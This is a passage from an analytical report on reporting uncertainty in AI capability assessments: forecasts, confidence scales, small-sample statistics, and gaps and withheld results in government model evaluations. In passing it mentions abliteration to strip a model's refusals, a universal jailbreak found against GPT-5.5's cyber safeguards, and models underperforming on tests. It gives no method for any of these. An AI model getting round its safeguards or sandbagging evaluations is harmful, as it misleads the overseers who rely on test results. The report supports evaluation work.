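A third proper use is in forecasts, as long as the author labels them as forecasts. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year, and that they would still improve by about 0.3 units a year through better methods if training compute stayed fixed. An assessor could use this to estimate how a chip shortage would affect next year's models, but not to describe a model that already exists.

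The case for legal thresholds is that they are easy to apply as a first filter. A regulator can't test every model, but it can ask for a count of training operations before a model exists, without access to the weights. The count doesn't depend on how well anyone wrote the prompts, and a model can't change it by underperforming. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and, in the EU, can contest the result. The filter is a poor way to clear models below the threshold, because a regulator that looks only at those above it won't notice a dangerous one below.

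Both kinds of error get worse over time. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies cross a fixed threshold, while better methods let more capable models stay under it. This helps explain the dispute over a bill Anthropic drafted, which would class models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Technology investor David Sacks objects that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's figures for its own 2026 models are a good argument that a threshold of 10^26 misses too many models, but they don't refute Sacks's objection that a lower one would cover too many companies.

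Lowering the compute threshold also helps only temporarily. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress. Legislators would then have to lower it again or, as the EU already allows, cover some models based on other evidence, including test results.

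## Forecasts, expert judgement and speculation

A legislator writing rules for the AI models of 2028 needs some idea of what they will be able to do, but nobody can test them yet. Assessors deal with this in four ways. They fit a trend to past results, extend the trend into the future, report what experts believe, or describe scenarios, which are possible futures with an account of how each could come about. Readers need different information to check each one:

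| Kind of statement | Example | What a reader needs to check it | When it becomes speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend | CAISI's line through each country's best models | The data, the rule for including models and the method | Someone applies it to models outside the data |
| Extension | AI agents will complete software tasks lasting days by 2030 | The trend, a reason to expect it to continue and a date | The words "if this continues" drop out |
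| Expert judgement | A 20% chance that AI progress will become three times as fast | Who answered, when, the exact question and how to settle it | It turns into "experts expect", with no date or probability |
| Scenario | AI progress stalls before 2030 | The assumptions and the early signs that would support it | Someone presents it as the expected outcome |

### Trends and their extensions

The International AI Safety Report gives a clear example of extending a trend. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The length of these tasks had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If this continues, agents will be able to complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 30-minute figure is a measurement, the seven-month doubling time is a fitted trend,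 and the figures for 2027 and 2030 are extensions of that trend. Because Bengio and colleagues state the condition and the dates, readers can check the arithmetic and later compare the forecast with what happened.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. A chart in the United Nations panel's preliminary report puts it at 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. If agents could handle 30-minute tasks at the start of 2026, and the doubling time is d months, the length after m months is

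30 minutes × 2^(m/d)

| Start of | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 hours | 19 hours |
| 2030 | 58 hours, or about seven working days | 690 hours, or about four months of work |

The table assumes that the faster rate also applies at 80% success. The two forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 12, although both start from the same measurement. The panel itself extrapolates that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but it gives no date, so nobody could show that this was wrong.

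Both extensions concern benchmark tasks rather than whole jobs. Bengio and colleagues point out that the tasks leave out common difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information, and that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses.

CAISI is more cautious with its trend lines for American and Chinese frontier models, and makes no forecast in the text of its report. But a reader who sees the shaded 95% band around each line might assume that 95% of future models will fall inside it. The band covers possible lines, not new models. CAISI uses a type called a Working–Hotelling band. For a line fitted to n models, it extends this far above and below the line at date t:

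W × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, t̄ is the average release date, and S measures how spread out the release dates are. W is a multiplier that makes the band valid for the whole line at once, and is about 3 for ten models. The 95% range for one new model is a different formula:

T × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

T is about 2.3 for ten models. The extra 1 is there because individual models scatter around the line, even if the line is exactly right. Suppose s is 50 points on CAISI's scale. At the average release date, the two formulas give:

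| Number of models | Band for the line | Range for one new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 47 points | ± 121 points |
| 100 | ± 12 points | ± 100 points |

With enough data, the band shrinks almost to nothing, while the range for a new model stays close to 100 points either way. Both get wider for dates further from the average date. Even the range for a new model assumes that progress continues in a straight line, and a chip shortage or a new training method could change that trend.

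CAISI would have to name a score, a date and a fixed set of benchmarks to turn its trend into a checkable forecast. The set needs to be fixed because CAISI changed its benchmarks between May and July 2026, and a model could reach the predicted score with one set but miss it with another.

### Expert judgement and a forecast that came true early

Experts can consider factors that a trend line leaves out, such as an expected shortage of electricity. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. The median rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, on the assumption that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long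 research projects. This conditional estimate is useful because the event that would change the forecasters' minds is observable.

Once the outcome is known, one can score such forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
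|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Forecasters' scores over many questions can show whose judgement deserves more weight, but a score on one question shows little. Scoring requires an agreed way to decide what happened. A forecast of "six years of progress in two" is hard to score because the answer depends on how one measures progress.

A question about a benchmark score is easier to settle. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI models a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by the spring of 2026.

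The comparison is inexact because the 88% covers three tiers of problems, from olympiad questions to research mathematics, whereas the forecast covered only undergraduate-level ones. But a model that solves 88% of the harder mixture would probably score at least 75% on the easier part. AI therefore seems to have passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early.

That is a large error, but it doesn't by itself show that the experts' probabilities were poor. A 50% chance of reaching 75% by 2030 includes some chance of reaching it by 2026. Judging the forecast requires knowing how large the experts thought that chance was, and Bengio and colleagues report only the 50% points.

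The panel also writes that AI systems won gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. It doesn't quote the predictions, so readers can't tell how wrong they were. In both cases progress was faster than forecast, which is a reason to distrust slow forecasts for mathematics benchmarks. The two cases are weaker evidence about forecasts in general, because people are more likely to write about surprises.

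### Scenarios

For the International AI Safety Report, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for 2030. Bengio and colleagues describe them in detail. In brief:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need close support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
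| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but can't robustly learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Together they cover nearly everything from stagnation to superhuman ability, so the set can hardly turn out wrong. The scenarios are more useful for planning than for prediction, because a government can check whether its policy would work in each one and watch for the conditions that would lead to it. "Progress stalls", for example, could follow a sharp fall in investment or a lack of major new methods.

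Comparing a scenario with a trend shows how much the scenario assumes. The 80% task length would reach a month of work (about 170 hours) in late 2030 if it doubles every seven months, and in early 2029 if it doubles every 4.6 months. The software part of "Progress continues" therefore requires about eight more doublings from the end of 2025, without any speed-up. The scenario also includes some physical tasks and learning on the job, which the software trend does not measure.

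The historical parallels make the scenarios easier to picture, but they aren't evidence. Aircraft speeds levelled off because of practical limits, and AI may or may not have similar limits.

### Likelihood and confidence

An assessor can be uncertain in two ways. Likelihood is how probable it is that a statement is true or an event will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who gives a new model a 50% chance of passing a test because they know nothing about it has low confidence, and a single test run might change their estimate completely.

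The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "probability yardstick" of standard terms for likelihood and a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. Analysts base the confidence rating on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last criterion would lower the rating for most judgements about AI.

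*Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2015, sets rules for how American intelligence agencies express uncertainty. It gives percentages for each probability term and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may not write "we have high confidence that an attack is likely", because readers might think the confidence makes the attack more probable.

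The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has a third system. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define its terms. The three systems use similar words for different ranges (the British figures are approximate):

| US intelligence | British intelligence | IPCC |
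|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
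| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Intelligence analysts in either country would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's upper ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers a 77% chance.

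The UK government prefers to express likelihood in words rather than exact numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The IPCC prefers numbers when it has enough information. An AI assessor may need both approaches. For example, CAISI can calculate a margin of error for a benchmark score, but not for the chance that an untested model is better.

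The IPCC bases its confidence in a finding on the evidence, rated limited, medium or robust, and the agreement, rated low, medium or high. Its authors use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

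Many statements about AI would fit this grid of evidence and agreement. There is robust evidence and high agreement that models have improved on science benchmarks, so an assessor can state it as a fact. Whether AI will greatly speed up AI research has limited evidence and low agreement, and a single probability would hide both the lack of evidence and the disagreement.

A formal scale doesn't guarantee consistent use. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the framework hasn't changed since 2010, although critics have said that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers may also interpret the words differently when the possible consequences are severe.

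### What "probably" means in CAISI's report

CAISI's statement that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release is an expert judgement based on tests. CAISI never gives the word a numerical meaning. The directive that defines it as 55–80% for American intelligence analysts doesn't apply to CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency. Readers could therefore take "probably" to mean anything from just over 50% to about 95%.

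CAISI's results table allows a partial check, because it includes one other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks with results for both. Its lead was seven points on the hacking puzzles, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate, and about two points or less on the other five. V4 Pro was two points ahead on PortBench and one point ahead in one of the mathematics competitions. Chance could explain most of these differences, so it is fair to say "probably" rather than "clearly". CAISI also had evidence beyond this table, since it fitted its ability scale to 35 models.

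The word could refer to several kinds of doubt: chance, open-weight models that CAISI didn't test, or whether these benchmarks are the right ones. A likelihood and a separate confidence statement would make this clearer. For example, with an invented range and rating:

> GLM-5.2 was likely (55–80%) the most capable open-weight model at its release. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because we tested a wide range of skills but found only small differences between the leading models.

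CAISI also changes its wording within the report. In the section on hijacking, CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. In the executive summary, it says the model "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated. The summary's claim is weaker and narrower, and "potentially" doesn't appear on any of the three scales.

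CAISI puts its judgement and its results in separate rows, much as ODNI requires intelligence analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also say that analysts should separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and explain any probability wording that isn't on PHIA's probability yardstick.

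### How the two international reports handle uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report's section on capabilities by 2030 describes the evidence in ordinary language rather than on a formal scale of likelihood or confidence. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from future risks for which the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They state that they considered evidence published before December 2025, and they end each topic with its evidence gaps and the difficulties for policymakers.

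They show disagreement by describing the competing views, sometimes with numbers, as in the forecasts of 20% and 8%. But they often write that "experts disagree" without estimating how many hold each view, so a reader can't tell an even split from a few dissenters.

Their numerical extrapolations are easier to check, and one appears to contain a mistake. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves two to six times a year, and write that progress at the upper bound could cut the computing needed for a given capability by 10 to 100 times by 2030. Readers can check this figure only because the report gives both a rate and a date. A sixfold yearly gain over four years comes to 6⁴, or about 1,300 times. A reduction of 10 to 100 times would require a yearly gain of roughly two to three times, near the lower end of their range.

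The United Nations panel's preliminary report has no formal confidence scale. According to its disclaimer, the report reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer is clear about the process but doesn't identify the points on which members disagreed. A separate section serves as a simple, one-level confidence rating by listing subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs and the misuse of biology by private actors.

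The panel presents disagreement about economic effects well. It gives forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explains that most of the disagreement remains even when experts assume the same AI progress. However, one headline number is unclear. The main text describes the median forecast of 1.2% a year for the United States as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth. Someone checking the forecast in 2030 wouldn't know which figure to use.

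The panel's account of future capabilities is harder still to check. It divides the future into three stages:

- The short term brings larger models and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- The medium term brings models capable of causal reasoning, along with networks of agents.
- The long term brings self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

The panel gives no dates or probabilities for any of the stages and describes no alternative path. It calls them "possible" trajectories in the heading, but in the summary at the top of the same chapter it drops that word and states that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". The summary's statement is a speculative forecast that is not labelled as one.

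The panel may be right about where AI is heading. The UN says the panel will publish regular assessments and shorter briefs as AI develops. If the panel gave a date and a rough probability for each stage, readers could compare those later reports with this one.

### The evidence dilemma

Both international reports describe an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues explain that governments may introduce ineffective or even harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

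People who want demonstrated harm before governments act argue that benchmark scores often overstate what a system can do in practice. The biology trial described earlier, for example, showed that models can do well on written tests without making a measurable difference to beginners in a laboratory. Adoption can also be slow. Medical AI that performs as well as doctors in research may need another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. A rule based on a forecast may therefore address a problem that never arises, and the rule can be hard to repeal.

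The opposing argument is that a high bar for evidence favours delay. The models in that trial were out of date when the results appeared. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months, it more than triples during a year-long study. Developers also hold much of the relevant evidence, so if governments must wait for proof, a company can postpone regulation by withholding its data. Some decisions are also irreversible. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

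At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). He argued, partly on political grounds, that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less influence governments and the public will have over the result. CAISI's mandate, by contrast, directs it to concentrate on demonstrable risks. That is a lower standard than demonstrated harm, since a test can show that a model can build an attack before anyone has used it to do so.

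A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, e is the share of it that the measure would prevent, L is the cost of the harm and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose the harm would cost 50 times as much as the measure. If the measure would prevent all of it, acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 2%. If it would prevent only a tenth, the probability must be above 20%. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who doubts that regulation works can therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about what to do.

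The formula leaves out the value of learning more. Waiting makes more sense if good evidence will arrive soon and any damage in the meantime is reversible. The formula also treats p as known, although estimates of p for many AI risks are little more than guesses.

Requiring the same standard of evidence for every measure makes the dilemma needlessly worse. A duty to report test results costs much less than a ban on releasing a model whose danger turns out to be imaginary, so a lower probability of harm can justify the duty. The reports also give governments better evidence for deciding whether to go further.

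## Reporting what is untested, unknown or withheld

CAISI's results table for GLM-5.2 compares five models on nine benchmarks. Of its 45 cells, 43 hold measured scores. The other two are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose score on the hacking puzzles is imputed and whose ExploitBench score is listed as "N/A".

Anyone who averages the scores has to decide what to do about the empty cell. The decision can change which of the two Chinese models comes out ahead:

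| Treatment of the empty cell | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores each model has | 75.3% | 70.6% |
| Count N/A as zero | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| Use only the eight benchmarks with scores for both | 75.3% | 76.8% |

The first method favours V4 Pro because it leaves out, for V4 Pro only, the test on which GLM-5.2 got its lowest score. The second treats V4 Pro's missing score as a total failure. Only the third compares the two models on the same tests, but it does not show how good V4 Pro is at attacking browsers.

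### What each label allows a reader to conclude

Assessors use a small set of phrases for missing or partial evidence:

| Label | Example | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not self-report | Z.ai on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities | CAISI knew of no published results when it wrote its report | Whether Z.ai ran any tests |
| N/A | V4 Pro on ExploitBench | There is no score | Whether the model would do well or badly |
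| Imputed | V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles | A statistical model predicts roughly this score | What V4 Pro would actually score |
| Preliminary | Kimi K3's cyber capabilities | More testing could change the result | In which direction, and by how much |
| Lower bound | How easily people can misuse GLM-5.2 | Misuse is at least this easy | How much easier it is |
| Not directly comparable | CAISI's measures of Chinese Communist Party talking points in 2025 | Each figure describes its own test | Whether the rate rose or fell |
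| Cannot rule out | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and weapons | The tests left the possibility open | Whether the model has the ability |

Some of these labels go out of date. CAISI correctly said in July that Z.ai had reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai later listed the model's score on CyberGym, a cyber benchmark, on its page for GLM-5.3. Anyone who copies "did not self-report" into a briefing today should add the date of CAISI's statement.

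The label "preliminary" is more useful when the assessor explains what is missing. UK AISI and CAISI say they ran a limited set of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but they don't say which further tests would make the result final. They updated the document on 12 August and still describe the results as preliminary.

"Cannot rule out" is the easiest of these phrases to misread. No finite set of tests can completely rule out an ability, so the phrase is true of almost any model and almost any danger. It is more informative when it explains a decision. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do so, but it would be wrong to report either that the model can help build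 such weapons or that the tests found nothing to worry about. When the results are simple counts, an assessor can make the phrase more precise by stating how large an ability the tests did rule out.

### What CAISI didn't test in GLM-5.2's safeguards

In an appendix, CAISI states that it did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. It mentions one way to remove them, "abliteration", which means editing the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse.

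CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but this finding applies only to the model as people download it. A criminal with some technical skill could run a copy modified to remove the refusals, which is why CAISI calls its results a lower bound. The report doesn't show how much work the modification takes or whether the modified model is still as capable. A team could answer both questions by making a modified copy, recording the work involved and rerunning the capability tests. CAISI gives no reason for leaving this out.

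The trained refusals may also have lowered some capability scores, since a refusal counts as a failure. The effect on GLM-5.2's hacking scores was probably small, because the model never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked. The effect could be larger for V4 Pro, which sometimes refused tasks in the British tests.

In biology, CAISI measured whether models answered sensitive questions and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. So although GLM-5.2 answered more readily, the results don't show how much its answers would help someone. Jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed, which a tester who counted only refusals would miss.

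Mythos Preview appears in the capability table but not in CAISI's list of models for the security and safeguard tests, so the report provides no evidence about whether Mythos Preview's safeguards are stronger or weaker than those of Opus 4.8. CAISI doesn't label or explain this gap, and readers can find it only by comparing two paragraphs of the appendix.

### No successes in 41 tasks

Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The usual formula for the standard error gives √(0 × 1/41) = 0 for this result, as if the agencies knew the model's success rate exactly. The formula doesn't work when a model fails every task or solves every one. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, lists GPT-5.5's score on a set of 30 mathematics problems as 100.0 ± 0.0.

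A better approach is to find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with 41 failures. If a model succeeds on a share p of such tasks, and the results are independent, it fails all 41 with probability (1 − p)^41. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^41 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) = 0.070

With no successes in 41 attempts, the data rule out success rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three, a shortcut statisticians often use when there are no successes, divides three by the number of attempts and gives 3/41, or 7.3%. Both figures are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval would run from 0 to 8.6%.

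A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all 41 tasks about one time in eight. The result therefore supports the claim "Kimi K3 built no full exploits in 41 tasks" but not "Kimi K3 can't build full exploits." The agencies would need 299 tasks without a success to bring the 95% upper bound on the success rate below 1%.

The 7% upper bound also applies only to similar tasks under similar conditions. All 41 flaws are in the same browser component, so the bound doesn't apply to less well-protected software. Kimi K3 might also do better with more time or different tools. The comparison with other models is better supported, because the strongest models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks (49%), far above Kimi K3's upper bound.

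The same method works for a perfect score. If GPT-5.5 solved all 30 mathematics problems, the lower bound on its success rate for similar problems is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90%.

### One success in ten attempts

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The standard error is 9.5 points, so the usual 95% interval would run from −9% to 29%, but a success rate can't be negative. An exact method gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%. A model at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model at the upper end would have the same chance of succeeding at most once.

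The width of this interval matters to anyone estimating the danger. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 2.5% chance of at least one success if the true rate were at the bottom of the interval, and a 99.7% chance if it were at the top.

UK AISI and CAISI compare this result with those of the most reliable closed models, which completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Fisher's exact test can show whether chance might explain such differences. Suppose that two models are equally good. One success in ten and six in ten make seven successes in 20 attempts, and the test calculates how often a random split of those seven between the two models would be at least this uneven:

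| Comparison | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 against 6 in 10 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10 against 7 in 10 | 2.0% |
| 2 in 20 against 12 in 20 (hypothetical) | 0.2% |

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if this probability is below 5%. The difference from six in ten is therefore borderline, and the difference from seven in ten is clearer. The last row shows how much ten more attempts per model would help if the success rates stayed the same.

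The comparison also probably exaggerates the gap between Kimi K3 and closed models slightly. At least four closed models had completed the attack in earlier tests, and the agencies give figures for the most reliable ones, whose results were probably helped by some luck.

The average number of steps uses more of the data than a count of complete attacks. But the agencies don't state how much the number varied between attempts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They write that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the best models on the network, which could mean that the difference passed a statistical test or only that it is large.

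### Conventions in medicine and defence

Other official bodies have had to report missing evidence for much longer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent medical experts, grades screening tests and other preventive care from A to D. When the evidence is too weak to weigh the benefits against the harms, the panel issues an "I" (insufficient evidence) statement instead. Studies may be missing, of poor quality or in conflict.

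In 2021 the panel issued an I statement on e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking, meaning the evidence was insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. It told doctors to direct patients to methods with proven benefits. A D grade would have required at least moderate certainty that e-cigarettes have no net benefit or do more harm than good. The panel's documents also describe the research that would fill the gap.

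The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Its annual reports discuss the adequacy of the testing separately from the weapon's performance. If there isn't enough data, the office can decline to judge whether the weapon is effective and recommend further tests, so the manufacturer can't present the missing rating as a pass.

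Both bodies follow the same rule: they report a gap as a gap, give the reason and explain what would fill it. Some AI assessments meet this standard, but others meet only part of it:

| Gap | Reason given | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on UK AISI's short cyber tasks | The weights weren't public yet | UK AISI said it would run the tests after their release |
| The final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | A configuration problem | A test of a correctly configured version |
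| V4 Pro on ExploitBench | None | Running the benchmark |
| GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals | None | Testing a modified copy |

The AI Security Institute handled the first gap well by giving the reason, the missing tests and the condition for running them. The second gap shows why the reason matters. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, so it was not known whether the product was still vulnerable. Readers would have assumed that it was if the institute had reported only the jailbreak, or that OpenAI had fixed the problem if it had reported only the update.

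An assessor can't list everything it didn't test. Labels matter most for gaps that readers would otherwise fill by guessing, such as an empty table cell or a model missing from one set of tests.

### What CAISI stopped publishing in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and security. It directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities.

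A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 8 November, the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

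Taken literally, that statement doesn't match the record. The centre's main publications from May onwards, according to NIST and other sources, were:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities | Assessment of a Chinese model |
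| Between late September and 24 November | Practices for preparing for incidents during training and testing | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

Publication continued despite the pause. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 less than six weeks after the Journal's report, followed by two more assessments of Chinese models. Guidance on methods also continued to appear, including the uplift draft that NIST released 16 days after the Associated Press story.

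NIST's list has two gaps that could explain the statement. It shows no new model assessment after 17 September, so by 8 November the centre had gone more than seven weeks without one. It also shows no assessment devoted to an American model since the centre became CAISI in June 2025, although its predecessor took part in a joint pre-release test with the British institute in late 2024. American models appear in CAISI's reports mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The June pause may have stopped CAISI from publishing its first assessment devoted to an American model, but there is no public evidence that it had one ready.

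According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The public record is therefore likely to contain more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones, even if every test is fair.

The published results for American models also became less specific. The GLM-5.2 report gives separate scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, gives only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The agencies may have wanted to reveal less, or just to produce a shorter document.

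In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. If a company says it follows the framework, readers can't tell what that involves without the text.

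### Withheld results are unknown results

When an agency keeps a result secret, people cannot safely infer what it shows unless they know how the agency decides what to publish. They often guess anyway. Some assume that the result must be alarming, and others that the government would have acted if there were a problem.

Suppose that one in five models an agency tests turns out to be dangerous. The share of dangerous models among the unpublished results depends entirely on the agency's rule:

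| What the agency publishes | Dangerous models among the unpublished results |
|---|---|
| 10% of all results, chosen without regard to what they show | 20% |
| 90% of reassuring results and 10% of alarming ones | 69% |
| 10% of reassuring results and 90% of alarming ones | 3% |

CAISI has not published such a rule, so readers can't draw either conclusion from its silence. Nor can they tell from its silence whether CAISI gave developers evidence privately. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing, reported its findings confidentially or not looked for the same problems.

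A government's actions are not a reliable guide to unpublished test results. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision, so the controls don't show what CAISI found.

### The security case for secrecy

The Journal's sources linked the pause to concern that advanced models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed test report could make such misuse easier by showing criminals which model is best at a certain type of attack, or which jailbreak works on it. The NSA may also want to test models on software flaws it hasn't disclosed, and publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws.

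The government also has reasons to keep a threshold secret. If a developer knows which score would make its product a "covered frontier model" under the order, it can aim just below that score. Companies that voluntarily give the government early access may also share less if they expect their results to become public.

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some details than for others. Working attack code and undisclosed flaws clearly need protection. An overall score reveals less and can be published without the sensitive details, as CAISI does when it releases PortBench scores but keeps the tasks private. Secrecy also achieves little for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test. It also makes defense harder for hospitals and banks, which need to know what attackers' models can do.

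In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd asks the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argues that open findings benefit the whole research field and that CAISI's reports have helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supports the administration's efforts to secure critical systems and praises the NSA's expertise.

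### Who controls the findings

The security case for withholding results is harder to accept because the people deciding what to publish have an interest in those results. Under the order, the NSA's director can both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Nobody outside the process can catch an error in either step. The director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's letter.

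CAISI's position has become less secure. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Chris Fall had replaced him. Fall resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

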